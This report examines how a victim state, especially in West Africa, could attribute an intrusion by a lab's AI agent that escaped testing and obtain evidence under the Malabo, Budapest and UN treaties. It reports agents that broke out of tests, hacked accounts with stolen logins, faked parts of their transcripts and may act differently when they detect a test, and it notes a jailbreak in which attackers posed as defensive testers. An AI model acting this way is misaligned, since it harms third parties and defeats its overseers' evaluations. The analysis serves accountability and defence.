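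The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the companies' July statements as accounts of one intrusion from opposite sides. It also advises scepticism about OpenAI's account until somebody corroborates it, because a story about a dangerously capable model is good marketing. False confessions by labs are probably rare, but the payment company should still check the one it receives. It could ask the lab for the time of the intrusion, the address the agent used and a few of the copied records. Even if its own logs are gone, it can compare those records with its database. A match would prove that the lab has the data, but not that the lab has disclosed everything its agent took.

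### If the lab said nothing

Suppose instead that the payment company notices the intrusion on 2 April and the lab never comes forward. The CSIRT can get an IP address, the times of the requests and a list of the pages requested from the web server's logs. The public registry would probably show that the address belongs to a large cloud company, which rents machines to thousands of customers. The cloud company knows which customer was renting the machine that day, but it is unlikely to tell a foreign response team without a formal request from the police.

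The team could learn a little more from the requests. If they came faster than a person can type and changed sensibly after each error, an AI agent would be a reasonable guess, though ordinary attack programs are fast too. The team could also ask its counterparts abroad whether they had seen the same address. That might help if the agent had scanned thousands of targets, but the imagined agent entered only one company's systems.

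The CSIRT probably couldn't identify the model, as it might have only a few dozen requests to examine. Hugging Face had specialists, thousands of recorded actions and some of the agents' own logs, and it still hadn't identified the model by 16 July.

So an honest report from the CSIRT would state that somebody, perhaps with an AI agent, had used a rented machine at a named cloud company to log in with valid passwords and copy customer records. The obvious interpretation would be theft, since the logs would contain no sign of a test.

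We can't tell from the Hugging Face case whether a richer country's police could have done better. Hugging Face alerted the FBI, but according to a Reuters report carried by CTech, it isn't clear whether the FBI ever opened a formal investigation. OpenAI identified the source of the intrusion before anyone could find out how far the police would have got.

National teams elsewhere had only the published account to work from. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) still referred to unnamed "attackers" on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public disclosure, which fairly reflected what outsiders knew.

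### Accusing the wrong party

An investigator tracing the Hugging Face attack would first have reached a customer of the cloud company Modal. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had hacked this customer too. The logins used on Hugging Face also belonged to real users, so police who stopped at either point would have been questioning victims.

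Test traffic can look like crime or espionage. OpenAI compares its agents' behaviour to the coordinated attacks of "traditional threat actors", and AISI's agents invented people and used an anonymity network. Anyone who saw this activity without the transcripts would have had good reason to suspect a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Before anyone knew the source, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the intrusion, which was a test gone wrong, as a shift from hacking with AI assistance to operations led by AI.

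Schneier thinks that if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model, the result "would be an international crisis", and he is probably right. In 2025 Anthropic attributed a large hacking campaign that used its Claude model to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so American officials could easily have blamed the Chinese state for another attack. The company could have truthfully said that its test had escaped, but nobody could have confirmed this without the lab's transcripts.

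The country where a model was developed is also poor evidence of who is using it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted the irony that an American company had turned to a Chinese model to defend itself against another American company's agents. An attacker could have downloaded the same model, so if Hugging Face had found the intruder using it, it would still have had almost no evidence of which country the attack came from.

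Publishing the evidence reduces this kind of suspicion. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI and METR released Chinese translations of their August reports. By then six weeks had passed since the attack, and a government under pressure might not wait that long.

A West African state could make a similar mistake. If the agent had passed through a hacked account belonging to a shop in a neighbouring country, the police there might arrest the shopkeeper. The two national CSIRTs might stop trusting each other, although each relies on the other for help. If the government wrongly accused a major power in public, it could lose aid, and other states might take its next complaint less seriously. While officials pursued the wrong suspect, nobody would be asking the lab to save its transcripts.

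The CSIRT could also make the opposite mistake and blame a lab for a state's attack. Now that people know agents can escape from tests, a state that has hacked a payment company could suggest that some lab's agent did it. The CSIRT's best protection against both mistakes is to publish what it has established without naming a culprit, as Hugging Face did on 16 July.

### Labelling test traffic

Labs could make their test traffic identifiable. An evaluator could add its name and a contact to each web request, or register the addresses from which it runs tests. Organisations that scan the internet for research already do something similar. Shadowserver, for example, gives its scanning machines names that show whose they are.

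In the imagined case, looking up the source address would have worked well because the agent reached the payment company directly from the evaluator's test environment. If the company had done this on 2 April, it would have found the evaluator and a phone number 116 days before the lab's message.

A label is less useful when an agent works through someone else's machine. Hugging Face would have seen unlabelled traffic from the machine of one of Modal's customers. But the traffic between OpenAI and that machine could have carried a label, so a second enquiry, to Modal or its customer, might have led to OpenAI.

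A label could spoil a test if the agent knew about it. Some malicious software behaves harmlessly when it detects that somebody is analysing it, and a model that recognises a test may do the same, which would make the evaluator think it safer than it is. To hide the label from the agent, a gateway outside the sandbox can add it after a request has left, and the register can be open only to response teams, so that an agent with internet access can't look itself up. The label might still change how a defender reacts, but that hardly matters for the payment company, which was never supposed to be part of the test.

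Forgery is a more serious problem, because a criminal could copy the label and hope that defenders ignored the traffic. Fortune (2025) reported that the hackers in the 2025 campaign similarly deceived the model by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing. A busy analyst might believe the same story. A register of addresses is harder to fake than a line of text, because the attacker would have to take over a registered machine.

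A label is therefore never a reason to let traffic in. The defender should block the traffic as usual and then call the number. If the lab finds no such test in its records, the label is probably forged. This assumes that someone at the lab answers the phone and checks the records honestly.

### Keeping the transcripts

If nobody notices the intrusion at the time, the label doesn't help, and attribution depends on the lab's records. Evaluators already use old transcripts. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built a tool that searches its past evaluations for cheating, and AISI is auditing its earlier tests for behaviour like that seen in July. Both searches are possible only because the evaluators kept their records.

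A legal minimum of one year for keeping records would have covered the known delays of 2026. Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Suppose each of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed had produced ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at about four bytes each. The records would take up roughly 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

The quality of the records also matters. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A CSIRT trying to match a transcript to one login in a server log would need the exact time. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, and agents had falsified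 parts of some. A retention rule should therefore cover network records made outside the sandbox, which an agent would find harder to alter.

Labs have understandable reasons not to publish all this. OpenAI let the reviewers quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning, to protect its intellectual property, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims. NIST, the American standards institute, still sees value in sharing transcripts. It cites SWE-bench, a programming test with public logs. After someone discovered that models could find answers in a project's version history, others used the logs to check how much this had distorted the published scores.

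The lab could keep the full transcript confidential and give the payment company the parts about the company's systems. This would not require anyone to publish the company's customer records.

### Outside review

The payment company would still rely on the lab to select those parts. METR has proposed a stronger check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers could run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

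The reviewers at OpenAI had less access than that. They couldn't run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of collecting it themselves. To test whether the data was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board.

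The three reviewers had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They also admit that worry about discouraging other labs from inviting reviewers affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. Their candour is reassuring, but a victim in another country might reasonably want a reviewer who doesn't depend on the lab's invitation.

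METR may become the usual reviewer. AISI also intends to work with it, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out plans for METR to review Anthropic's own incidents. The terms of these reviews matter to victims because they determine what the reviewers look for. The OpenAI review had seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour, but not the extent of the break-in. A national CSIRT could ask for another question on which addresses in its country the agents had contacted.

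## The Malabo Convention and the other treaties

If the lab refused to share its transcripts, neither the payment company nor the police in the West African capital could force it to. The victim state would have to ask the United States to obtain them, and states usually make such requests under a treaty. Three cybercrime treaties could matter: the African Union's Malabo Convention, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and the new United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. Of the three, only the Budapest Convention currently gives African states a way to request evidence held in California, and most of them haven't joined it.

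### Malabo's history and members

The African Union's leaders adopted their convention on 27 June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. It needed 15 ratifications to take effect, and *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) shows how slowly they came. Senegal was the first to ratify, in 2016. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification on 9 May 2023, and the convention took effect on 8 June, almost nine years after its adoption.

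The African Union's official list of 8 July 2024 (African Union, 2024) has 16 parties to the Malabo Convention: Angola, Cabo Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. Some writers say there are 15, which was correct until São Tomé and Príncipe joined in February 2024.

Another 13 states, including Nigeria, South Africa and The Gambia, had signed but not ratified, so the convention didn't bind them. The remaining 26 members of the Union had done neither. The Union can be slow to update its records, but Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) also counted 16 parties in October 2025.

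### What the convention requires

The Malabo Convention covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybersecurity. The table lists its cybersecurity provisions and shows how binding each one is.

| Articles | What a party has to do | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Develop a national cybersecurity policy and a strategy to carry it out | Binding, but the state decides what is adequate |
| 25 to 27 | Pass cybercrime laws, identify critical infrastructure and set up institutions that respond to incidents | Binding, with the same freedom |
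| 28, legal assistance | Encourage agreements on mutual legal assistance | Only encourages |
| 28, information | Encourage bodies such as CSIRTs that exchange information on threats | Only encourages |
| 29 and 30 | Make unauthorised access, interference with data and similar acts crimes, for companies as well as people | Binding |
| 31 | Give judges powers to search computers and have data preserved | Binding |
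| 34 | Negotiate over disputes, then try mediation or other peaceful means | Binding, but no court or arbitrator can decide the dispute |

So a party has to arrange for somebody to respond to incidents, but it doesn't have to set up a national CSIRT. In West Africa, a victim can't infer much about whether a state has a team from its membership of the convention. Six of the 12 ECOWAS states are parties, and three of those six (Cabo Verde, Guinea and Senegal) are missing from Dominioni and Hinkel's list of countries with a national CSIRT. Of the six that aren't parties, four have a team.

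Article 31 would probably help the payment company most. It requires states to let an investigating judge order anyone to preserve, for up to two years, data that might be lost. A judge in the capital could issue such an order for the company's server logs on the day the lab's message arrived, but the order would have no force in California.

In Article 29 of the Malabo Convention, each party promises to make sellers of information technology have independent experts check their products for safety and vulnerabilities, and disclose what the experts find. A state could try to apply this to AI models on sale in the country, but it would be much harder to apply it to an unreleased model in a test abroad.

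The data-protection part doesn't require anyone to give notice of a breach. The African Union (2014) adopted the text before most African states had such rules. It obliges whoever controls personal data to take precautions against unauthorised access, but sets no duties for when those precautions fail. The transparency principle comes closest to requiring notice, but the detailed rules under it concern what people should learn when someone collects their data. The reporting deadlines in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Zambia therefore come from national laws.

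### Why the largest states have stayed out

Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) names seven influential states that hadn't ratified the convention: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. The 2025 Chatham House article attributes this mostly to the convention's structure. A government that likes one part of the convention has to accept all of it, but African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, with their own definitions and rules of evidence.

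Kenya also has doubts about the convention's content. Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, describes a widespread belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern than the convention. It isn't clear how far ratification has got, because Naliaka reports both that the Cabinet approved it in 2025 and parliament has yet to vote, and that campaigners are urging the Cabinet to approve it.

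Critics want the convention revised. Diallo points out that AI and other technologies have matured since 2014 and raise legal questions that the convention doesn't answer. According to the policy brief Naliaka describes, which two civil society organisations commissioned, the convention has no regulation of AI, no means of enforcement across borders and no safeguards for rights.

The brief nonetheless recommends joining now, because only parties can propose amendments. That is a fair point, but a state that joins to fix the treaty may wait a long time. An amendment would take effect under the same rule as the convention itself, which took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed.

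Others want states to ratify the convention as it stands because of the protection it already offers. Janet Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, said in October 2025 that without it millions of people remain exposed to unlawful surveillance and digital attacks, according to allAfrica's *African States Urged to Ratify Malabo Convention On Digital Rights*. This argument is strongest in countries without a data-protection law, since ratification would oblige them to pass one and set up an independent authority.

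In *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks and that its institutions need practice in working together. He proposes a regular continental exercise, which might simulate an attack on mobile-money platforms. Such an exercise would probably help the payment company more than another country ratifying Malabo would. But practice can't replace the legal power to make an unwilling company hand over evidence, and Malabo doesn't provide that power across borders.

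### The three treaties compared

The Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and took effect in 2004. It originated in Europe, but any state can apply to join. The UN convention borrows heavily from it.

| | Malabo | Budapest | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 16 states; open only to African Union members | 82 states, including the United States, Britain and 13 African countries | Needs 40 ratifications; 21 African states have signed |
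| Data preservation | A national judge can order it for up to two years, but there is no procedure for requests from abroad | National orders last up to 90 days and can be renewable; another party can request preservation for at least 60 days | As in Budapest |
| 24/7 contact point | None | Every party must have one | Every party must have one |
| Accidental harm | Unclear; the basic offence of unauthorised access doesn't mention intent | Not covered | Not covered |

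The two African figures in the table are from INTERPOL in June 2026, and both need some updating. Chatham House gave the same figures in October 2025.

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in May, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and should soon have more. On 22 July, the parliament of Seychelles voted unanimously to accede, according to Seychelles Nation's *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Seychelles should become the fourteenth African party once its government deposits the formal document. Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique also have invitations to join, which run until 2029, according to a status list in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Togo, The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau, whose first 48 hours after an incident would differ so much, seem to be outside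 the convention.

The count of 21 African signatories of the UN treaty dates from the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It may be too low by now, because states can sign until 31 December 2026. The treaty takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. An earlier UN convention on organised crime needed the same number and took about two and a half years to reach it, so the new treaty is very unlikely to be in force yet.

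Malabo's weakness on cooperation was clear early on. Jamil (2016), in *Comparative analysis of the Malabo Convention of the African Union*, went through it article by article and found no procedure for mutual assistance, no way to have data preserved in another country, no 24/7 network and no "production orders", which compel a company to hand over data. In his view, the convention can't serve as a legal basis for cooperation on cybercrime, even between its own members. Jamil wrote for a project of the Council of Europe, which promotes Budapest, but readers can check these gaps against Malabo's text.

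The other two treaties also have critics. Rights groups fear that governments will use the UN convention's investigative powers against journalists and opponents, and Chatham House notes that African governments have already used national cybercrime laws to restrict free expression. Chatham House also says that most submissions that shaped the UN text came from Western countries, whose standards may not suit states with few investigators. Such a state could ratify the treaty and still be unable to carry out its duties.

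### What a 24/7 contact point does

A 24/7 contact point is an office that a treaty requires a state to keep reachable at all hours for urgent requests about electronic evidence. It is usually part of the police or the prosecution service. Under the Budapest Convention, it gives technical advice and legal information, arranges for data to be preserved, and helps collect evidence and locate suspects. If it can't do these things itself, it must be able to coordinate quickly with the authorities that can.

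Unlike the national CSIRT, the contact point can start a legal process abroad, but only if its government has staffed it with trained people. INTERPOL found that African parties to the Budapest Convention run their contact points inconsistently. A state that isn't a party to that convention may still be able to join a similar network run by the G7 group of rich countries, or send its request through INTERPOL's channels, which INTERPOL describes as often overwhelmed.

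The Budapest Convention also allows a state to share useful information from its own investigations without a request. If the FBI investigated the Californian lab and came across the West African victim, it could tell the police in the victim's country. But the convention doesn't require this, and INTERPOL found that African parties apply this provision inconsistently too.

### A request for the transcripts under Budapest

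Suppose the victim state is a party to the Budapest Convention, as Ghana and Nigeria are. Its police open an investigation on Monday 3 August and want the lab's transcripts and the network records of the test. The lab has admitted the intrusion but won't provide anything more.

1. The police ask their 24/7 contact point to have the evidence preserved. It sends a request to its American counterpart in the Justice Department, naming the suspected offence, the facts, the records and the company that holds them. It also has to say that a formal request will follow. A well-prepared office could do this in a day or two.
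2. The American authorities tell the lab to keep the records. If they do so on 5 August, the treaty requires preservation until at least 4 October. The lab doesn't have to hand anything over yet.
3. A prosecutor or judge in the victim state writes the formal request for mutual legal assistance. The ministry of justice checks it, has it translated into English if necessary, and sends it to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs in Washington. This could easily take one or two months. If the request arrives before the preservation runs out, the records remain protected until the Americans decide.
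4. Lawyers in Washington check that the request describes a crime and explains why the lab's records would help to prove it. They may also check whether the conduct would be a crime in the United States. A vague request goes back with questions, which can cost months.
5. An American government lawyer applies to a federal court for an order. The lab can comply or contest it.
6. The records go to Washington, which sends them to the ministry of justice in the victim state. The ministry passes them to the investigators.

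Requests like this have generally been slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. In 2014 the committee of the Budapest Convention's parties found that six to 24 months was normal. These figures are old and give only a rough guide. If the United States received a complete request on 1 October 2026 and took six to 24 months to answer, the transcripts would arrive between April 2027 and October 2028.

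Preserving the records is therefore urgent. American law lets the authorities require communications and computing services to keep records for 90 days, and then for another 90. A lab that sells access to its models probably counts as such a service for its customers' data, but it is less certain that this power covers the transcripts of a private test. If it doesn't, the authorities would need a different kind of order or the lab's cooperation.

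The evidence in Europe is easier to get. The payment company can download its own database records and give them to the police. For anything that only the cloud company can see, the state would send a separate request to the European country, following the same steps.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention is meant to shorten some requests by letting investigators ask a service provider in another country directly for a customer's name and contact details. Morocco and the United States both signed it when it opened in May 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*. If a lab has said nothing and the police have only an IP address at an American cloud company, the protocol could help them find out who was renting the machine, but they would still need the longer procedure to get the transcripts.

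### The same request under Malabo or the UN treaty

If the victim state is a party only to the Malabo Convention, as Togo appears to be, it can't invoke the treaty against the United States, which isn't a party and can't become one. Article 28 requires the victim state to use existing means of cooperation, so in practice it must find another legal basis.

A country could request help under a legal assistance treaty with the United States. Nigeria has one, but most West African states don't. Without a treaty, a court in the capital can send a formal letter asking an American court for help. The letter typically goes through the justice ministry, the foreign ministry and the embassy before reaching Washington. American law allows the authorities to help, but no treaty obliges them to. Getting help this way would probably take a year or more.

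The larger risk is losing the evidence during that year. The police could ask the FBI or INTERPOL to have the records preserved, and the FBI might well agree. But the state would be relying on the goodwill of a country whose company is under investigation.

A request under the UN convention would look much like one under Budapest, with a contact point, a preservation request and then a formal request between justice ministries. For now it would fail, because too few states have ratified the convention and the United States didn't sign it in Hanoi. If the United States and the requesting state both joined, preservation could be as quick as under Budapest. The rest would probably take as long as it does now, since the same officials in Washington and the same courts would handle it.

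The UN convention could still help through the technical assistance and training it promises, which African governments pushed for in the negotiations. INTERPOL attributes some delays in mutual legal assistance to unclear points of contact and officials' unfamiliarity with international rules, and training could reduce both.

If AISI, the government institute, had run the test, the West African state would be asking Britain for records of the British government's own work. The Budapest Convention obliges Britain to consider the request, but it also lets a state refuse assistance that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Britain could plausibly use that exception to withhold details of how it tests AI models for hacking ability.

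In any of these cases, the lab could voluntarily hand over the transcripts. They are its own records, so it has much more freedom to share them than it would a customer's messages. A voluntary copy could arrive within days, while the formal route takes months or years. The police would still need to show a court that the copy was complete and unaltered. Under Malabo, digital evidence is admissible if the court can identify its source and somebody has kept it in a way that protects its integrity. The lab could therefore help by sending a signed statement with the files.

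### Treaties for deliberate crimes

The Budapest Convention and the UN convention both limit the crime of illegal access to acts "committed intentionally". On the known facts of the imagined case, nobody at the lab or the evaluator intended to enter the payment company's systems. National criminal law would determine whether the model itself could have the necessary intent, but the treaties were written for people and companies.

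Malabo is less clear about the state of mind required. Its basic offence is gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, with no mention of intent. Jamil warns that several of its offences could therefore apply without any guilty state of mind, even to lawful police work. Others require that a person act "fraudulently", which may require more than Budapest does. He suspects a translation problem, since the French word *frauduleux* can simply mean illegal.

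A state could in theory read the basic offence literally and criminalise accidental intrusions. That would be a bad way to help the payment company, because the same law could apply to a security researcher who connected to the wrong machine. It would also complicate requests to other countries for help, since Malabo calls on states to respect double criminality, under which they cooperate only over acts that are crimes in both countries. The main American computer crime law requires intentional access, so the United States could reply that the act was not a crime under that law.

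A request doesn't have to prove intent, though. The police need a reasonable suspicion, and an intrusion with stolen passwords looks deliberate at first. An unhelpful lab might prolong that suspicion. But if the lab persuades everyone in its letter that the intrusion was an accident, the victim state may have no crime to investigate. Without an investigation, it can't use the criminal treaties to get the transcripts, which are the best way to check whether the letter is true.

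Governments still think mainly about criminals. allAfrica's *Sécurité numérique* (2026) reports that East African officials at a conference on the UN convention in Antananarivo in November 2026 discussed online fraud, money laundering, the sexual exploitation of children and malicious uses of AI. A test agent that escapes through carelessness doesn't quite fit any of these categories.

Under a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, a state where a nuclear accident occurs must promptly notify any country that radiation may reach. States have no comparable duty when an AI agent causes harm abroad. If they did, the United States would have to tell the West African government about the payment company, but only once it knew about the intrusion, and California's reporting law probably wouldn't have required the lab to tell anyone.

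## How earlier cross-border cases in Africa were handled

African organisations have suffered attacks from abroad before, and court papers, police reports and press investigations show how some of those cases ended. None involved an AI agent, but most of the victims depended at some point on people in another country. Times in the table are measured from the first attack unless noted otherwise.

| Case | First to notice | Who identified the source | Who acted | Time | What the victim received |
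|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonestar, Liberia | The company and its customers | German and British police | Courts in Germany and England | 16 months to the arrest, over 7 years to the damages | $5.4 million, before legal costs |
| eCitizen, Kenya, and MTN Nigeria | Users | The FBI, with private companies | American prosecutors | About 8 months to the arrests | An end to the attacks, but no known payment |
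| African Union headquarters | The Union's technicians, reportedly | Nobody officially | The Union itself | 5 years to discovery, reportedly | New servers, which it bought itself |
| Two INTERPOL operations, 2025–26 | Varied | African police, with data from companies | African police | One to two months per operation | Part of $7.3 million in recovered money |

### Liberia: the attacks on Lonestar

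From October 2015 to February 2017, a British hacker named Daniel Kaye attacked Lonestar, a Liberian mobile phone company that is part of MTN, Africa's largest mobile group. He used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a network with so much traffic that real users can't get through. Kaye worked for Avishai Marziano, chief executive of Lonestar's main rival, Cellcom Liberia. The plan was to annoy Lonestar's customers until they switched, according to *The hacker who took down a country*, The Business Standard's profile of Kaye. Kaye first used rented attack services. In September 2016 he built his own network of hijacked security cameras, known as a botnet, and Marziano agreed to pay him $10,000 a month.

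That autumn, half a million cameras were sending traffic to Lonestar's servers, and its 1.5 million customers lost their internet connection for days. Monrovia's largest hospital was offline for about a week. The attacks were obvious, but Liberia had little chance of finding out who was responsible because it lacked even basic computer crime laws. On 8 November the information minister, Eugene Nagbe, appealed for help on French radio from Paris, where he had no email or working bank card. The attacks continued for another three months.

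The police forces that eventually found Kaye were from countries his botnet had also hit. On 27 November it crashed Deutsche Telekom routers, affecting nearly a million customers in Germany. In January somebody used it to attack two British banks, Lloyds and Barclays, and demand money. Britain's National Crime Agency and the German federal police investigated, with support from the FBI. The German police traced a username to an email address, then to a Skype account and a Facebook page in Kaye's name. He had made little effort to hide his identity because he assumed nobody would care about an attack on a company in Liberia.

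British police arrested Kaye at Luton Airport on 22 February 2017, less than three months after the German outage but 16 months after the first attack on Lonestar. The comparison is a little unfair, because the early attacks were weak and Lonestar's own records show the worst effects only from July 2016. Even counting from then, Lonestar waited about seven months for the arrest.

Private researchers helped too. Marcus Hutchins, a British security analyst, traced the botnet to a server and wrote to its operator, warning that attacking banks would bring intelligence agencies after whoever was responsible. The attacks on the banks stopped, but those on Liberia continued. Shadowserver also redirected the botnet's traffic to its own machines, as Computer Weekly's *Top UK hacker-for-hire jailed* reports.

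Kaye confessed in Germany and received a suspended sentence. Germany then returned him to Britain, where he pleaded guilty over the attacks on Lonestar. In January 2019 a London judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison. Bloomberg's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019) quotes the judge as calling the crime a "cynical and financially driven attack". British prosecutors had dropped the charges over the banks because Kaye said he had only rented out the botnet. He was therefore imprisoned for harming a Liberian company, although the harm to British banks had helped bring in the British police.

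### Lonestar's claim for damages

In 2018 Lonestar sued Kaye, Marziano, a Cellcom employee called Ran Polani, Cellcom's former parent company and Orange Liberia (formerly Cellcom Liberia, which the French group Orange bought in 2016) in London. The trial judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye* (2023), records that none of the three men took part. The former parent withdrew before the trial, saying it was short of money, so only Orange Liberia fought the case at trial.

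Both sides in Lonestar's case agreed that Liberian law applied. *Hackers for Hire* (Kell and Kingston-Splatt, 2023) explains how an English judge worked out what that law was. The judge considered evidence from three experts, including a former chief justice of Liberia, and doubted that Liberian courts would adopt the English claims Lonestar relied on, such as conspiracy. But he found that Liberia has a general claim called "damages for wrong", broad enough to cover a breach of the country's telecommunications act. Lonestar, a Liberian company, could therefore get compensation despite the country's weak computer crime laws.

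The judge found all five defendants liable, according to a 2023 notice from Brick Court Chambers, where Lonestar's barristers work. The two companies were liable for what Marziano and Polani had done. Marziano also owed exemplary damages, an extra sum meant as punishment.

Lonestar claimed about $50 million but won only $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for wasted expenditure, according to Ashurst's *The importance of valuing your case within 'the bounds of permissible optimism'*. Interest brought this to $5.4 million. The award did not exceed an earlier settlement offer from Orange Liberia, so Lonestar had to pay Orange Liberia's legal costs from the date of that offer. Orange Liberia had to pay only 40 per cent of Lonestar's costs from before the offer.

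The two sides' legal costs came to $23 million. If half of that was Lonestar's and, on a generous estimate, it recovered 40 per cent of its whole share, it would still have paid $6.9 million itself. That is more than the award, so Lonestar probably lost money on the case unless it collected a good deal from Marziano.

Poor evidence was part of the reason. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* (2023), Lonestar had not kept technical data showing the effect of many of the attacks. The court put most of Lonestar's losses down to its weakening market position. Lonestar's only witness of fact was a senior MTN executive who oversaw several West and Central African markets, of which Liberia made up only about 3 per cent. He had received at most three emails about the attacks in their first nine months. Nobody who had worked at Lonestar in Liberia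 at the time gave evidence.

Lonestar did much better on its repair costs. Computer Weekly reports that it spent about $600,000 on defences against the attacks, close to the $0.7 million the court awarded for wasted expenditure. This is mildly encouraging for the imagined payment company, whose losses would mostly be repair costs, which it could prove with invoices.

### Kenya and Nigeria: Anonymous Sudan

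In late July 2023 a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan announced that it had attacked eCitizen, the portal through which Kenyans use thousands of government services. Kenya's government confirmed an attack and said that no data had been lost. In the following weeks the group also claimed an attack on MTN Nigeria. Both were DDoS attacks, which disrupt a service by flooding it with traffic, so users noticed at once. The group's name suggested that it was Sudanese, but some security companies suspected it was a Russian front.

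With prominent help from private companies, American investigators eventually identified two Sudanese brothers, according to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024). Police arrested the brothers in March 2024 in a country that the Americans declined to name. Investigators seized the group's programs and computers, and its network made no more attacks, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). The prosecutor wouldn't tell the Post whether the United States would seek the brothers' extradition.

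The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer* (2024), shows that harm to the United States drove the case. It charges both brothers with conspiracy and the younger one with damaging computers at Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and a Los Angeles hospital. Of the 145 acts it lists in support of the conspiracy charge, 80 are listed under attacks on the United States, including one on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Five concern Kenya, including an attack on a government services website in February 2024, but not the eCitizen attack of July 2023. Nigeria appears only in a list of countries, and MTN doesn't appear.

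Prosecutors naturally choose the attacks they can most easily prove to a local jury. Kenya and Nigeria benefited from the arrests, but in the indictment the prosecutors asked for any forfeited money to go to the United States and mentioned no payment to an African victim. Both African countries had cybercrime laws, which Liberia had lacked, but they too relied on a foreign investigation.

### The African Union headquarters

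A reported intrusion at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa was much less noticeable than the attacks on Lonestar and eCitizen. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed sources inside the Union, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night from 2012 to 2017. China had paid for the building, and a Chinese company had built it. Technicians reportedly became suspicious because the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were empty.

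The African Union reportedly bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them. China's ambassador to the Union called the story absurd, and the chair of the Union's Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, said the allegations were false. No court or international body has made a formal finding, and nobody has published technical evidence that would settle the matter.

The Union may have denied the story because it was wrong, or because it didn't want to quarrel with an important partner. Either way, replacing the servers didn't require anyone to accept blame.

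A later case at the same headquarters went better in one respect, because a foreign team noticed the theft and knew whom to tell. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the Union's staff had found hackers copying footage from its security cameras after a warning from Japan's national response team. The Union had not noticed the theft itself. An internal memo linked the hackers to a suspected Chinese group, and China denied involvement.

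### INTERPOL's joint operations

African police forces also run large operations together. INTERPOL describes Operation Sentinel, in October and November 2025, as the largest coordinated action against cybercrime in African history. Police in 19 countries arrested 574 people and recovered about $3 million. In Operation Red Card 2.0, from December 2025 to January 2026, police in 16 countries arrested 651 people and recovered more than $4.3 million. INTERPOL linked the networks in the two operations to $66 million in losses, so the police recovered about 11 per cent of that amount. INTERPOL doesn't say how much of the recovered money went back to the victims.

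The figures for an earlier operation, Serengeti 2.0, are less reliable. INTERPOL announced about 1,200 arrests in August 2025, but its 2026 assessment gives 120.

INTERPOL credits the operations partly to its secure communications network and partly to companies that shared intelligence in real time. Relying on companies makes sense for police forces with few tools of their own. A security company can see malicious addresses worldwide, but it needs the police to find and arrest the person using them.

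Routine cooperation is harder. In INTERPOL's 2025 survey, which covered 36 countries, 89 per cent of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the most significant barrier to investigations, and 72 per cent reported slow data exchange between agencies. Yet only half reported significant challenges in cases involving several jurisdictions. The questions presumably differed, and some forces may handle few such cases.

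Police also struggle to get records from companies. Telephone companies often refuse to hand over certain logs without a court order, and getting one can take weeks. INTERPOL says police lack clear legal channels for requesting data from Meta, TikTok and other platforms. The share of countries reporting improvement in their work with companies fell from 89 per cent in earlier assessments to 44 per cent, though that doesn't mean cooperation got worse.

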